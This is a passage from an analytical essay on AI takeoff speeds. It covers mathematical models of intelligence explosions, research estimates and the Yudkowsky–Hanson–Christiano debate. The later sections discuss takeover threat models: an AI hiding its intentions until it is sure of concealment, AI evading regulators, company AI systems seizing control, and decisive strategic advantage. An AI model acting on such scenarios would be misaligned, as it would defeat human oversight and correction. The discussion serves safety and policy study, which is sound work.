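In these models, the AI researchers become more numerous or faster but not more intelligent, so Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. He treats it as something like a lower bound, because the AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. He is not sure that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. A curve with an asymptote might still fit an intelligence explosion well for a while, until something the equation omits becomes dominant. In the same way, an exponential curve describes the growth of bacteria in a dish well for the first few hours, before they run short of food.

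### Faster than exponential without an asymptote

The power A^r is convenient, but AI research need not follow it. Ord replaces kA^r with an arbitrary function f(A) and works out which functions would make A reach infinity in a finite time.

To do this, he adds up the time that the climb takes. At level A, capability is rising at speed f(A), so a small further rise dA takes a time of dA/f(A). The whole climb from the starting level A₀ takes

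t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If this integral is finite, A has a vertical asymptote at time t*. If it is infinite, A eventually passes every level but is finite at any given time. Both cases require f(A) to stay positive as A grows, because otherwise growth would stop.

When f(A) is A^2 and A starts at 1, the integral is 1. When f(A) is A log A, the integral diverges, but very slowly. Starting from about 2.7, A would take only 5.4 units of time to reach 10^100. This is doubly exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. If A started at 10, it would be 523 after one unit of time, about 24 million after two and more than 10^20 after three. Under the plain exponential dA/dt = A, it would reach only 201 after three units from the same start. A process can therefore outgrow every exponential without having a vertical asymptote, which is impossible in the standard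 model.

A log A might be realistic if its two factors have different causes. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each becomes slightly more productive as the population grows because they learn from one another's work. If that benefit rises with the logarithm of the population, total progress is proportional to A log A. Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the singularity, thought a mathematical singularity unlikely. Ord notes that Kurzweil preferred the A log A form in 2003 because he found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

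Still, Ord's result would be mostly a curiosity on its own, because the range of functions between an exponential and an asymptote is narrow. Replacing log A with (log A)^1.01 brings the asymptote back, and a slight tendency for ideas to get harder to find could push growth below the range.

### Generation time

The continuous equation also assumes that each improvement immediately contributes to the next. In practice, an AI system has to help design, train and test a successor before that successor can do work. Ord compares this to audio feedback when a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The howl grows in steps about a tenth of a second apart, because the sound has to cross the gap each time.

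In the stepwise version, each round adds f(A) to A. If f(A) is A^2 and A starts at 1, the next values are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is far faster than exponential, but every value is finite, whatever f is. The continuous version reaches infinity after one unit of time, when the stepwise version has finished its first round and reached 2.

Whether there is an asymptote then depends on how long the rounds take. Ord calls the length of a round the "generation time", a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. If the generation time never falls below some minimum greater than zero, only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so there is no asymptote.

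If generation times keep shrinking, infinitely many generations can fit into a finite time, but only if the times shrink quickly enough. Generations lasting half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on add up to one year. Generations lasting one year, half a year, a third and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total length has no limit.

Ord's theorem combines this with a condition on the improvements. A has an asymptote if and only if

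- the generation times add up to a finite total, and
- the improvements add up to infinity.

He calls the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about taking infinitely many steps in a finite time, and the second the boundlessness condition. Both are necessary, however strongly the other holds. If the Zeno condition fails, only finitely many rounds happen before any given date, so A is still finite. If the boundlessness condition fails, A stays below some ceiling even after infinitely many rounds. If both hold, infinitely many rounds finish by a certain date, and A passes every level by then.

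Ord gives two examples to show how sharp this is. Suppose the first round takes a year in both.

In one case, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A reaches 2,048 after three rounds. After the fourth, a little over two years in, it has 620 digits. A has no vertical asymptote, because the rounds shorten too slowly for their total time to stay finite.

In the other case, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This curve has an asymptote about a century away, but a year before that, A has risen by only about 460. People would have far more reason to fear the process without the asymptote. The theorem classifies curves by their behavior in the limit, which may be a poor guide to how fast they rise during people's lifetimes.

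Generation time is also easy to confuse with doubling time. A loop that doubles capability every month has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two months, but half the generation time. If each round in the A^2 example takes a year, the average doubling time falls from a year in the first round to 34 days in the fifth, and keeps falling towards zero. But the generation time is still a year, so there is no asymptote. Falling doubling times are therefore evidence of faster-than-exponential growth, but not of an asymptote.

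### Solomonoff's doublings

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a loop with a shrinking generation time in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). In Ord's simplified version, computers double in speed every two years, and AI running on those computers takes over the research that makes them faster. The first doubling takes 24 months. The AI researchers then work twice as fast, so the next takes 12 months, the one after that 6, and so on:

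24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 48 months

Computing speed would be infinite after four years, though Solomonoff's own figures implied a slower takeoff. According to online notes on *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, he assumed a doubling every four years and progress proportional to the number of computer scientists. He put the asymptote 11 years after human-level AI researchers equalled human ones in number.

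Now suppose no doubling can take less than 1.5 months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make the new chips. The first five doublings are unaffected and take 46.5 months. After that, speed doubles eight times a year, a 256-fold increase.

| Month | Speed with no floor | Speed with a floor of 1.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 24 | 2 | 2 |
| 36 | 4 | 4 |
| 42 | 8 | 8 |
| 45 | 16 | 16 |
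| 46.5 | 32 | 32 |
| 48 | Infinite | 64 |
| 60 | – | 16,384 |

The floor removes the asymptote, but computers would still become 256 times faster in the fifth year alone, so anyone who had to respond would have little reason to feel reassured.

Ord considers some floor on generation times very likely, and thinks an intelligence explosion might go through several phases. Progress is exponential while people do the research. As AI takes over, generation times fall and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once they can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, then levels off as capability nears a ceiling. That ceiling might be the limit of intelligence itself, or much lower. A shortage of training data or a weakness in the original design might stop the process early, so superintelligence reached this way need not be close to omniscient.

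### How quick and how large

The minimum time a loop takes depends on what it has to build. Ord's examples range from decades, for a successor to the lithography machines that print today's most advanced chips, to seconds, for changes to the software that gives a model tools and instructions. Very short loops improve only a small part of the system, and they would probably run out of improvements quickly if the model itself stayed the same.

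In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate the delays for three loops. They measure progress in effective compute, which counts cutting an algorithm's computing needs to a tenth as equivalent to having ten times as many chips.

| What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone accelerates | Possible increase in effective compute |
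|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a leading model | 50% | 10^12 |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make enough new chips | 65% | 10^6 |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 10^5 |

The software loop is the fastest but the least likely to keep accelerating. If it stalls, the other two could still drive an explosion, and the paper puts the probability that all three together would accelerate at about 90 per cent. These figures, which the paper describes as very rough, leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

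The 50 per cent figure is based on an estimate of how much software improves when research effort doubles. If the efficiency of AI software more than doubles, progress accelerates. In Jones's equation, the number of doublings is λ/β, which is above 1 exactly when r is. Past efficiency gains in several areas of AI suggest between 0.8 and 3.5 doublings. After adjusting for other kinds of progress, Davidson and his co-author Tom Houlden arrive at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The central estimate implies acceleration, but the range includes values below 1, at which the explosion would soon end.

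Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. Software has probably improved faster. If that continued, the first systems that could fully automate AI development might produce far more advanced ones within months, even without new chips.

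A 10^12-fold increase in effective compute would equal about four jumps like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, if effective compute keeps translating into capability as it has in recent years. To get the factor of 10^12, Davidson and colleagues suppose that training the first AI at the level of top human experts takes about 10^29 operations, while a human brain learns with about 10^24, so matching the brain's efficiency would give a factor of 10^5. They then allow another factor of 10^7 for improvements beyond the brain.

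The second factor is much less well supported than the first. In a comment on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a co-author explained that the estimate came mainly from interviews in which people guessed how large such gains might be. The co-author agreed with critics that the true uncertainty was far wider than the range in the simulations, and that the model should have put more probability on very dramatic explosions.

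Davidson and colleagues think a takeoff of minutes, hours or days is very unlikely, because training alone takes months and computing power is limited. But if AI shortened these delays, they can't rule out effective compute eventually doubling every day, which would pack three years of growth at the recent rate of about tenfold a year into ten days. One of their reasons is that fruit flies, which have small brains, can double their numbers in about a day. They add that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, so chips might take longer to copy.

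They also describe a bumpier path that forecasters have largely neglected. The software loop quickly raises effective compute about a thousandfold, then slows down. Further progress then depends on new chips and factories, and accelerates again only later. The pause might give people a second chance to respond, although the systems would be much more capable by then.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), extends these models beyond the AI laboratories to a network of research sectors that make one another more productive. For example, better software helps chip designers, and better chips help software researchers. Growth also pays for more research. The paper includes a proof that growth becomes explosive if these technological and financial feedback loops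 are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of research tasks in other sectors produces a singularity within six years.

The 5 per cent is an assumption about how widely automation spreads, so the six years depend on diffusion as well as on what AI can do. According to the paper, bottlenecks don't change the result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. Ord objects instead to the use of continuous equations, a common approach for which he cites the paper as an example, and in which any growth faster than exponential leads to an asymptote. If generation times have a minimum, the asymptote disappears, but the years of acceleration before it might look much the same.

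### When the next step is an experiment

Training runs are a bottleneck for research on AI itself. If a takeoff also depended on new drugs, materials or machines, the time needed for experiments would further limit its speed. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Hendrik Luuk (2026) argues that the uncertainty that makes intelligence useful also limits how fast it can act.

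In Luuk's model, a researcher faces a large pool of hypotheses, of which only a share p would lead to progress. Intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β, the researcher picks the best available hypothesis, and otherwise picks one at random. The chance that any given test succeeds is therefore

β + (1 − β)p

Every test takes the same time, however intelligent the researcher. Suppose a test takes a month and one hypothesis in ten is productive. A researcher with β at 0.9 succeeds about every 1.1 months and one with β at 0.1 about every 5.3 months, so the more intelligent researcher is nearly five times faster. If only one hypothesis in a hundred is productive, the advantage grows to about eight times, almost entirely because the weaker researcher now needs more than nine months. The stronger one still needs about 1.1 months, and no amount of intelligence could bring that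 below one month.

Luuk poses a dilemma for people who expect a fast takeoff through physical inventions. If good hypotheses are easy to find, superior intelligence makes little difference. If they are hard to find, it makes a large difference, but it saves only the time that others would have wasted on bad hypotheses, and the necessary tests still take time. The advantage also can't exceed the ratio of the two values of β, which is nine in this example. In Luuk's simulations, even a researcher who always picked the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, compared with 9.4 when tests were a hundred times faster.

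The cap on the advantage is a weak result because it follows from the definition. β can't exceed 1, so the model allows no intelligence beyond always picking the best hypothesis on a given list. A real superintelligence might add better hypotheses to the list, run many tests at once or invent a test that takes a day instead of a month. The ratio can also be very large, and one comparison in the simulations had a cap of 1,000. The floor set by the time each test takes is more robust, and it closely resembles Ord's floor on generation time.

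Luuk accepts that purely digital work is an exception, because a computer can sometimes run a test in seconds. The software loop is digital, so this exception could apply to it. But a digital test can also be slow, as when the experiment is a three-month training run for a new model.

### What measurements can reveal

A forecaster who knew k, r and today's level of A could use the equation to calculate the exact date of the asymptote, even though growth before it would be extremely fast. But nobody knows these inputs, and Ord shows that measuring them can't fully solve the problem.

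Both the integral and the theorem depend on what happens out to infinity, but measurements cover only a finite stretch. In Solomonoff's example, the histories with and without a floor are identical for 46.5 months. They first differ in the sixth doubling, which finishes at 47.25 months if there is no floor. An observer with perfect data would have about three weeks' notice of which history was real. Slow growth so far doesn't exclude an asymptote either, because faster growth later can make up for it.

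Suppose an AI system's capability rises by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. Under the standard equation, this would imply an asymptote. But if the monthly rate simply keeps rising by ten percentage points, capability grows about 310-fold in a year and never reaches an asymptote. Ord would still count increasing returns as some evidence for an explosion, but he thinks the evidence is limited unless people also know how far generation times can fall. That is one reason he suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times.

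Whether AI progress counts as faster than exponential can also depend on how it is measured. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players. But Elo is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown roughly exponentially. The choice of scale usually doesn't affect whether progress has an asymptote, because if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm.

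Some measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. For example, the evaluation organisation METR estimates the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. An infinite estimate would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks METR tests, but the system might still learn slowly or lack originality.

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population data. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), which appeared a month before that date, mentions the forecast. The date has now passed, and the population is a little over eight billion. The forecast failed because people soon started having fewer children, a change that could not be predicted from the earlier data.

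*The Singularity Has a Distribution* adds randomness to the standard equation, so that an explosion has a range of possible dates instead of a single one. Researchers can then ask how early an observer could distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth. That question is more useful for policy than the exact date of the asymptote, since hardly anyone expects growth to actually become infinite.

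### What the equations leave out

None of these equations has a term for reversibility. Capability always rises in Ord's analysis because he requires f(A) to stay positive, which amounts to assuming that nobody halts the process. If the operators deleted their newest system and went back to the previous one, A would fall and the equation would no longer apply.

Ord mentions ways in which self-improvement might cause lasting harm. One misaligned AI system could corrupt all its successors, or a company a few months ahead could gain such a large lead over its rivals that it wins everything. Speed makes both more likely but isn't sufficient for either. The corruption would also have to go unnoticed or be impossible to repair, and the rivals would have to be unable to copy the leader's methods or stop it by other means.

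Davidson and colleagues think a software explosion could concentrate power in one country or even one company, since it needs only existing chips and algorithms. An explosion that also depended on mines, power stations and chip factories would involve many countries. Many more people would be able to interrupt this slower kind of explosion, so it may also be easier to stop.

Rapid progress can be dangerous even if the growth curve has no asymptote and no added acceleration. Ord warns that AI might make research ten times faster, so that each year brought a decade of progress at the old human rate. AI would then make thirty years' worth of progress at the old rate while a government took three years to pass a law.

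## The dispute between Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano over slow and fast takeoff

Growth equations can produce almost any kind of takeoff, depending on numbers that nobody has measured well, so much of the argument about takeoff has relied on history and analogy. The best-known exchange began in November 2008, when Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, an event they called "foom". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, later published the posts as an ebook, along with a live debate the two held on the same question in 2011.

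Yudkowsky expected AI capability to rise suddenly in one place. In his scenario, as Haggstrom (2013) describes it, an intelligence explosion leads within perhaps weeks or even hours to a system able to take over the world.

Hanson expected a takeoff more like the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. Gears led to steam engines, which led to railways. Many different people made the improvements, and nobody can name the day Britain industrialised. He also thought that the first human-level AIs would be computer copies of human brains. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), a summary of the debates, the blogger Scott Alexander notes that this now looks less likely, because machine learning has progressed much faster than brain copying.

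Hanson's gradual change would still be fast. According to *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (2021), part of a project that maps arguments about AI risk, he expects the economy to double every few weeks or months. World output now takes about 25 years to double. An economy that doubled every two months would be 64 times larger after a year.

### Christiano's test

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano revived the gradual view in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. Bostrom had classified takeoffs by how long they would take, but AI Impacts, a research group, points out that it is usually unclear what would count as a takeoff. Christiano proposed a test using economic statistics, which counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

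Doubling in four years requires average growth of about 19 per cent a year, which the world economy has never come close to. So even a "slow" takeoff begins with the fastest growth in history, and output may then double in a year.

The post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple example. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 100, the figures are:

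| Year | AI output | World output | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 | 101 | – |
| −3 | 4 | 104 | 2% |
| −2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| −1 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 1 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

World output almost doubles in the four years to year 0, and a little ordinary growth in human output would take it past double. Output then doubles in one year, so this takeoff is slow by Christiano's test. Yet AI adds only 2 per cent in the first of the four years, which could be mistaken for a mild boom. By the time anyone had figures for the second year, when AI adds 7 per cent, the one-year doubling would be less than two years away.

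If AI output quadrupled every year instead, world output would grow by only about half in the four years before the first year in which it doubled. That takeoff would count as fast, but the two takeoffs might feel almost the same to people living through them.

Christiano argued that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact, sooner, because weaker systems would already be transforming the world before superintelligence arrived. In written comments published with a conversation between the two (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Yudkowsky objected that "sooner" assumes superintelligence arrives on the same date whether takeoff is slow or fast. He thought that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later too, which would also put AI's large effects further in the future. Without the assumption of a shared date, Christiano's argument safely supports only the claim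 that these effects would begin before superintelligence arrived.

The post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects that people predictably hear "slow" as a forecast that AGI is a long way off. In fact, the test can rule out a slow takeoff on a given date quite early. If world output first doubled within a single year in 2031, a slow takeoff would require an earlier doubling, between the start of 2027 and the end of 2030 at the latest. But in the example above, growth in 2027 would look almost normal, so an observer could learn very little from that year's figures.

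### Whether a slightly worse AI would matter

Christiano's main argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, which would have almost as large an effect on economic growth and military power. The world would therefore already be changing very fast when superintelligence arrived.

Yudkowsky mostly accepted that a slightly worse AI would come first, but denied that its effect would be nearly as large as its successor's. The first nuclear reactor's slightly worse predecessor was the same pile of uranium and graphite an hour before it went critical, and it produced hardly any power. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo contained few new ideas but still broke the trend in playing strength. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95 per cent of its ideas handled a tenth as many transactions.

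Alexander illustrates the point with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. A year's rise from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, while a year's rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. Progress is perfectly smooth on the right scale, but nobody knows beforehand which scale is right.

Christiano and Yudkowsky debated at length why humans have built spaceships and chimpanzees haven't, though their brains are similar. Christiano argued that evolution was not selecting chimps for science or technology, so a small change could make them much more useful in those areas. AI companies do look for usefulness, because customers pay for it, so they should find the easy improvements early. Yudkowsky answered that evolution wasn't selecting early humans for nuclear engineering either. Brains that had evolved for chipping flint and outwitting other people turned out to be general enough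 for it, which suggests that a small change in design can bring ability in many fields at once.

The chimp example shows that such a jump is possible, but it is much weaker evidence about how likely one is when thousands of engineers are searching for every intermediate step. The history of technology doesn't settle the question either. Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts found ten large, well-documented jumps in 38 technological trends, but they had looked for trends that might contain one, so the proportion can't be used as a base rate.

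Christiano and Yudkowsky had the same disagreement about AI that improves AI. Christiano expects systems that are mediocre at this to come before any that are great at it. Yudkowsky thinks the mediocre systems might be used only briefly, for a dozen experiments inside one company, and that the company would then set a successor to work on improving itself. Christiano gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one third. The AI of 2026, which solves open mathematical problems without being superintelligent, fits his expectation of powerful precursors fairly well, but world output is nowhere near doubling in four years.

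### Speed, jumps, concentration and trends

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* separates several questions that "slow or fast?" runs together.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI that improves AI cause an intelligence explosion? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Will there be a jump around human-level AI, apart from self-improvement? | Yes | No | No |
| How fast will the economy grow? | Ever faster, with no significant doublings on the way | Ever faster, with complete doublings of about a year on the way | Doubling every few weeks or months |
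| Will many systems have comparable power? | No | Yes | Yes |

Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano are closer to one another on how quickly takeoff would happen than they are to a sceptic. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* gives the sceptic's doubling time as years or longer. Unlike Hanson, Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that there will be an intelligence explosion. He and Yudkowsky differ mainly over whether a jump comes before it and whether one project ends up with most of the power.

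Speed does not directly lead to concentration. If an explosion accelerated every project equally, none would pull ahead. A jump makes concentration much more likely, because one project presumably makes it first. Very high fixed costs could also leave only a few leading projects, even if progress were smooth.

They also disagree about which trends are informative. Christiano thinks world output is a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military ones. Yudkowsky expects output to stay on trend almost to the end. In his main scenario, it keeps growing at about 5 per cent a year and then "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". Part of his reason is that regulation delays the economic benefits of AI. If an AI can design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, patients still have to wait for trials and approvals, so output barely changes. Only an AI that could get round the regulators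 would noticeably affect the output statistics, and by then it would be too late for them to serve as a warning.

Someone who believed this could forecast next year's output accurately without learning anything about how close superintelligence was. Christiano's test measures diffusion as well as capability. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* separates the two into a capabilities takeoff, meaning how quickly AI improves around the level of AGI, and an impact takeoff, meaning how quickly AI's effect on some part of the world grows.

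### What each disagreement changes

Alexander draws practical advice from the debate. In a slow takeoff, people will notice that something alarming is happening before it becomes a disaster. They can test AIs slightly below human level and get governments involved. In a fast takeoff, most people will still think transformative AI is thirty years away, and researchers must have a theory of alignment ready without any trial and error. So the slower the takeoff someone expects, the less they should work on getting every technical detail right beforehand, and the more on steering governments and companies. The advice is sensible, but the benefits he attributes to slowness have different causes.

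Warning signs depend mostly on whether AI abilities improve continuously and whether anyone can see what the earlier systems are doing. Yudkowsky gives an example in which continuous improvement isn't enough. An AI that could hide only 95 per cent of what its actions meant would have a reason to do nothing suspicious, while one that was certain of hiding everything would have a reason to act. A small improvement in concealment would therefore cause an abrupt change in behaviour, and the operators would have seen only good behaviour from the earlier system.

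He also doubted that people would respond sensibly to a warning if they saw one. He pointed out that during the Covid pandemic, governments did not rush to build more vaccine factories once rich countries had most of the doses they needed.

How much institutions can do in response depends on how many months or years takeoff lasts. Davidson expected AI to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, which is shorter than one term of most parliaments. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year. If training AGI needed only about 10^31 operations with the algorithms of 2020, he would give a 40 per cent chance that takeoff lasts less than one year. The forecast has no sudden jump, but in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep for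 anyone to want to ski down.

Using earlier AI to make later AI safe requires both continuity and time. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during a takeoff is more valuable than time before it, so it is worth giving up some years now to have more later. This trade makes sense if researchers can use the later years to study systems that closely resemble the dangerous ones, and perhaps use them as assistants. A jump between the two would make it a bad trade, because what worked on the earlier systems might fail on the later ones. A long takeoff would also help little if the systems concealed their behaviour. Some writers think speed makes no difference to the outcome, because humanity gets only one try however fast takeoff is.

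Who has to be persuaded depends on whether one AI project pulls ahead of the others. If one does, safety depends largely on a few people. They could get it right without lobbying politicians, but nobody could stop them if they got it wrong. If many projects keep pace, competition and politics will shape the result, and there will be many opportunities to influence it, though no single group will be able to control it.

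### From a short lead to lasting power

Speed may cause irreversibility by making a short lead more valuable. Suppose an AI company is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and AI makes research ten times faster for both. The rival is then five years behind at the old pace of research. In weapons or hacking, that might be enough for a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all the others. If the leader used this advantage to shut down its rivals' research, they might never catch up.

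The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that this could happen even in a soft takeoff, meaning something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He restated the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He thinks that since industrialisation, a thirty-year lead in technology has plausibly been enough for one power to dominate the world. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, the necessary lead shrinks to between three years and about four months, and companies quite often have leads of that length today.

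By this standard, the company in the example would fall well short, with five years' worth of progress instead of thirty. With a six-month lead, research would have to be sixty times faster. But the thirty-year figure is only a rough historical judgement, and a narrower lead in one especially dangerous technology might be enough.

Kokotajlo then found a serious mistake in his own argument. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the leader has 100 ideas that its rivals lack, and the rivals find 200 ideas a year, the lead is six months. If the rivals speed up to 2,000 ideas a year, the same 100 ideas give a lead of only 18 days. To stay six months ahead, the leader must widen the gap to 1,000 ideas. The claim that six months becomes five years depends on the assumption that the leader has done this.

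A leader that made all its own discoveries could gain a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo compares two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. But if 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, most of the acceleration is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The lead then grows slightly in distance but shrinks dramatically in time. He concludes that his original argument was wrong, and that the more widely a takeoff is distributed, the harder it is for anyone to gain a decisive advantage.

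The argument therefore depends heavily on how concentrated research is. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. A commenter suggested that spying, leaks and theft might not speed up as much as research, which would make ideas easier to hoard. Kokotajlo agreed and thought this made a decisive advantage more likely than in earlier periods of acceleration, but he was unsure whether it would outweigh the effect of shrinking leads.

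Christiano accepted part of the argument too. He agreed that a major world power could pull ahead in technology and easily win a war, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated, but he did not think the same of companies. Kokotajlo answered that small groups often gain control of large ones. He argued that a company would not need to fight the US government if it could take over the government with AI-assisted lobbying and activism, and that the company's own AI systems might have taken over the company first.

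Even a decisive advantage, meaning the ability to take over the world, is not irreversible in itself. Whoever has it may be too cautious or too ethical to use it, or may try and fail. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it let the monopoly lapse. A temporary lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses it to stop others from catching up and can keep doing so.

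A loss of control could also become irreversible without any such lead. Kokotajlo later argued that a point of no return would probably come before AI speeds up the growth of world output. If so, Christiano's test would classify the takeoff correctly, but too late for anyone to act on the result.

### From "gradual" to "there will be time"

Reassuring arguments about AI often treat gradual progress as if it guaranteed time to respond. *Why They Disagree* finds examples of this in episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast* from 2018 to March 2026. It uses language models to break each guest's reasoning into premises, then compares the arguments of guests who reached opposite conclusions. On existential risk, about two thirds of the underlying disagreements concerned causes or forecasts, and 11 per cent concerned values.

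Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said that superintelligence would emerge gradually. Developers would first build systems as smart as a cat and then work upwards, adding guardrails as they went. Engineers made jet engines safe this way, by refining them over decades. Yampolskiy, in a different episode, argued that existential risks allow no second chance.

The analysis traces their dispute to three independent disagreements. They differ over whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could make the failures of rogue ones recoverable, and whether the usual history of countermeasures applies to harms from which nobody recovers. Only the first concerns speed. The other two are about irreversibility, so they would remain even if Yampolskiy conceded the first. Engineers can learn from a failed jet engine because they and their factories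 survive the failure.

Ten guests based their arguments only on progress being narrow and gradual, and just two on the time society would have to respond. The second argument is better because it includes a way that slow progress would help, but it still depends on several premises.

Gradual progress must also be slow compared with the institutions that have to respond, which it was not in Davidson's forecast. The early systems must fail in ways that people outside the laboratory can see. Those people must then agree on what the failures mean, and act even if their competitors would gain from carrying on. They must apply their remedies before the point of no return, and those remedies must also work on more capable systems.

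LeCun expects many developers to be building AI at the same time and breakthroughs to spread quickly through the industry, so that no single actor gains a lasting advantage and people can use good systems against rogue ones. If he is right, some failures that would otherwise be permanent would be reversible. But that depends on power being widely distributed and on the good systems being reliable, and gradual progress doesn't guarantee either condition.

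## The argument that humanity gets only one try

Yampolskiy's point that existential risks allow no second chance is central to an argument in Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. MIRI now hosts a revised version of the essay. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, repeated the argument for general readers in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

In the essay, Yudkowsky attributes nearly all of the danger to the need to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs an AI intelligent enough to kill everybody if it is misaligned. He thinks the problem is solvable in principle, and that people would find out which ideas work if they had a century and unlimited retries. Such ideas may be very simple and still take a long time to find. For decades, most neural networks used sigmoids, fragile S-shaped functions, before researchers found that it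 works much better to pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Yudkowsky expects people to have only similarly fragile alignment methods when they make the first critical try.

He would also settle for less than perfection, accepting a powerful AGI that did some enormously useful job with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing over a billion people.

The argument has five steps:

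1. At some point, people will build AI that could overpower humanity if it tried.
2. Until then, they can test their alignment methods only on AI that could not.
3. The methods must still work on the more powerful AI, under conditions that no test has reproduced.
4. If they fail there, the AI kills or disempowers everyone, and nobody is left to correct the mistake.
5. Researchers understand AI too poorly to get this right the first time.

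Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the first critical try will almost certainly fail.

Tests are limited to weaker AI almost by definition, because nobody could learn from a test that killed everyone when it failed. This limit matters because the weaker AI is in a different situation. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, compares such a test to making a colleague called Bob the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would be a safe dictator of the country. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still refuse him the job, so his good behaviour in the town is little evidence of what he would do with an army.

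Researchers could try to trick a weaker AI into believing it could take over, and train it not to. But an AI that falls for the trick is less capable than one that could really take over, and an AI that has been told about a weapon is in a different situation from one that has built it. Researchers could also study the AI's internal states to predict how it would react to a real opportunity. They would need a theory of how its mind changes as it becomes superintelligent or builds successors, and the real opportunity would be the theory's first full test. Soares had already argued in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that at least some parts of a design will depend on a theory of cognition working on the first high-stakes attempt.

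Yudkowsky and Soares use a thought experiment to show how badly a well-tested theory can fail in new conditions. Aliens promise Earth great wealth if it completes an interstellar delivery and destruction if it fails. Earth's scientists have just discovered Newton's mechanics, which has made many successful predictions and has only a few small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. But the theory breaks down near the speed of light, so the delivery would fail. The example shows that such a failure is possible, not that it is likely. Engineers used the same theory to land people on the moon on the first attempt. Whether aligning a superintelligence is more like the delivery or the moon landing depends on facts about AI, which can't be established by analogy.

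### Speed and the deadline

None of the five steps mentions speed. Another page of the supplement, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, says the argument requires only that AI keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people, and that "it doesn't matter much whether that happens quickly or slowly".

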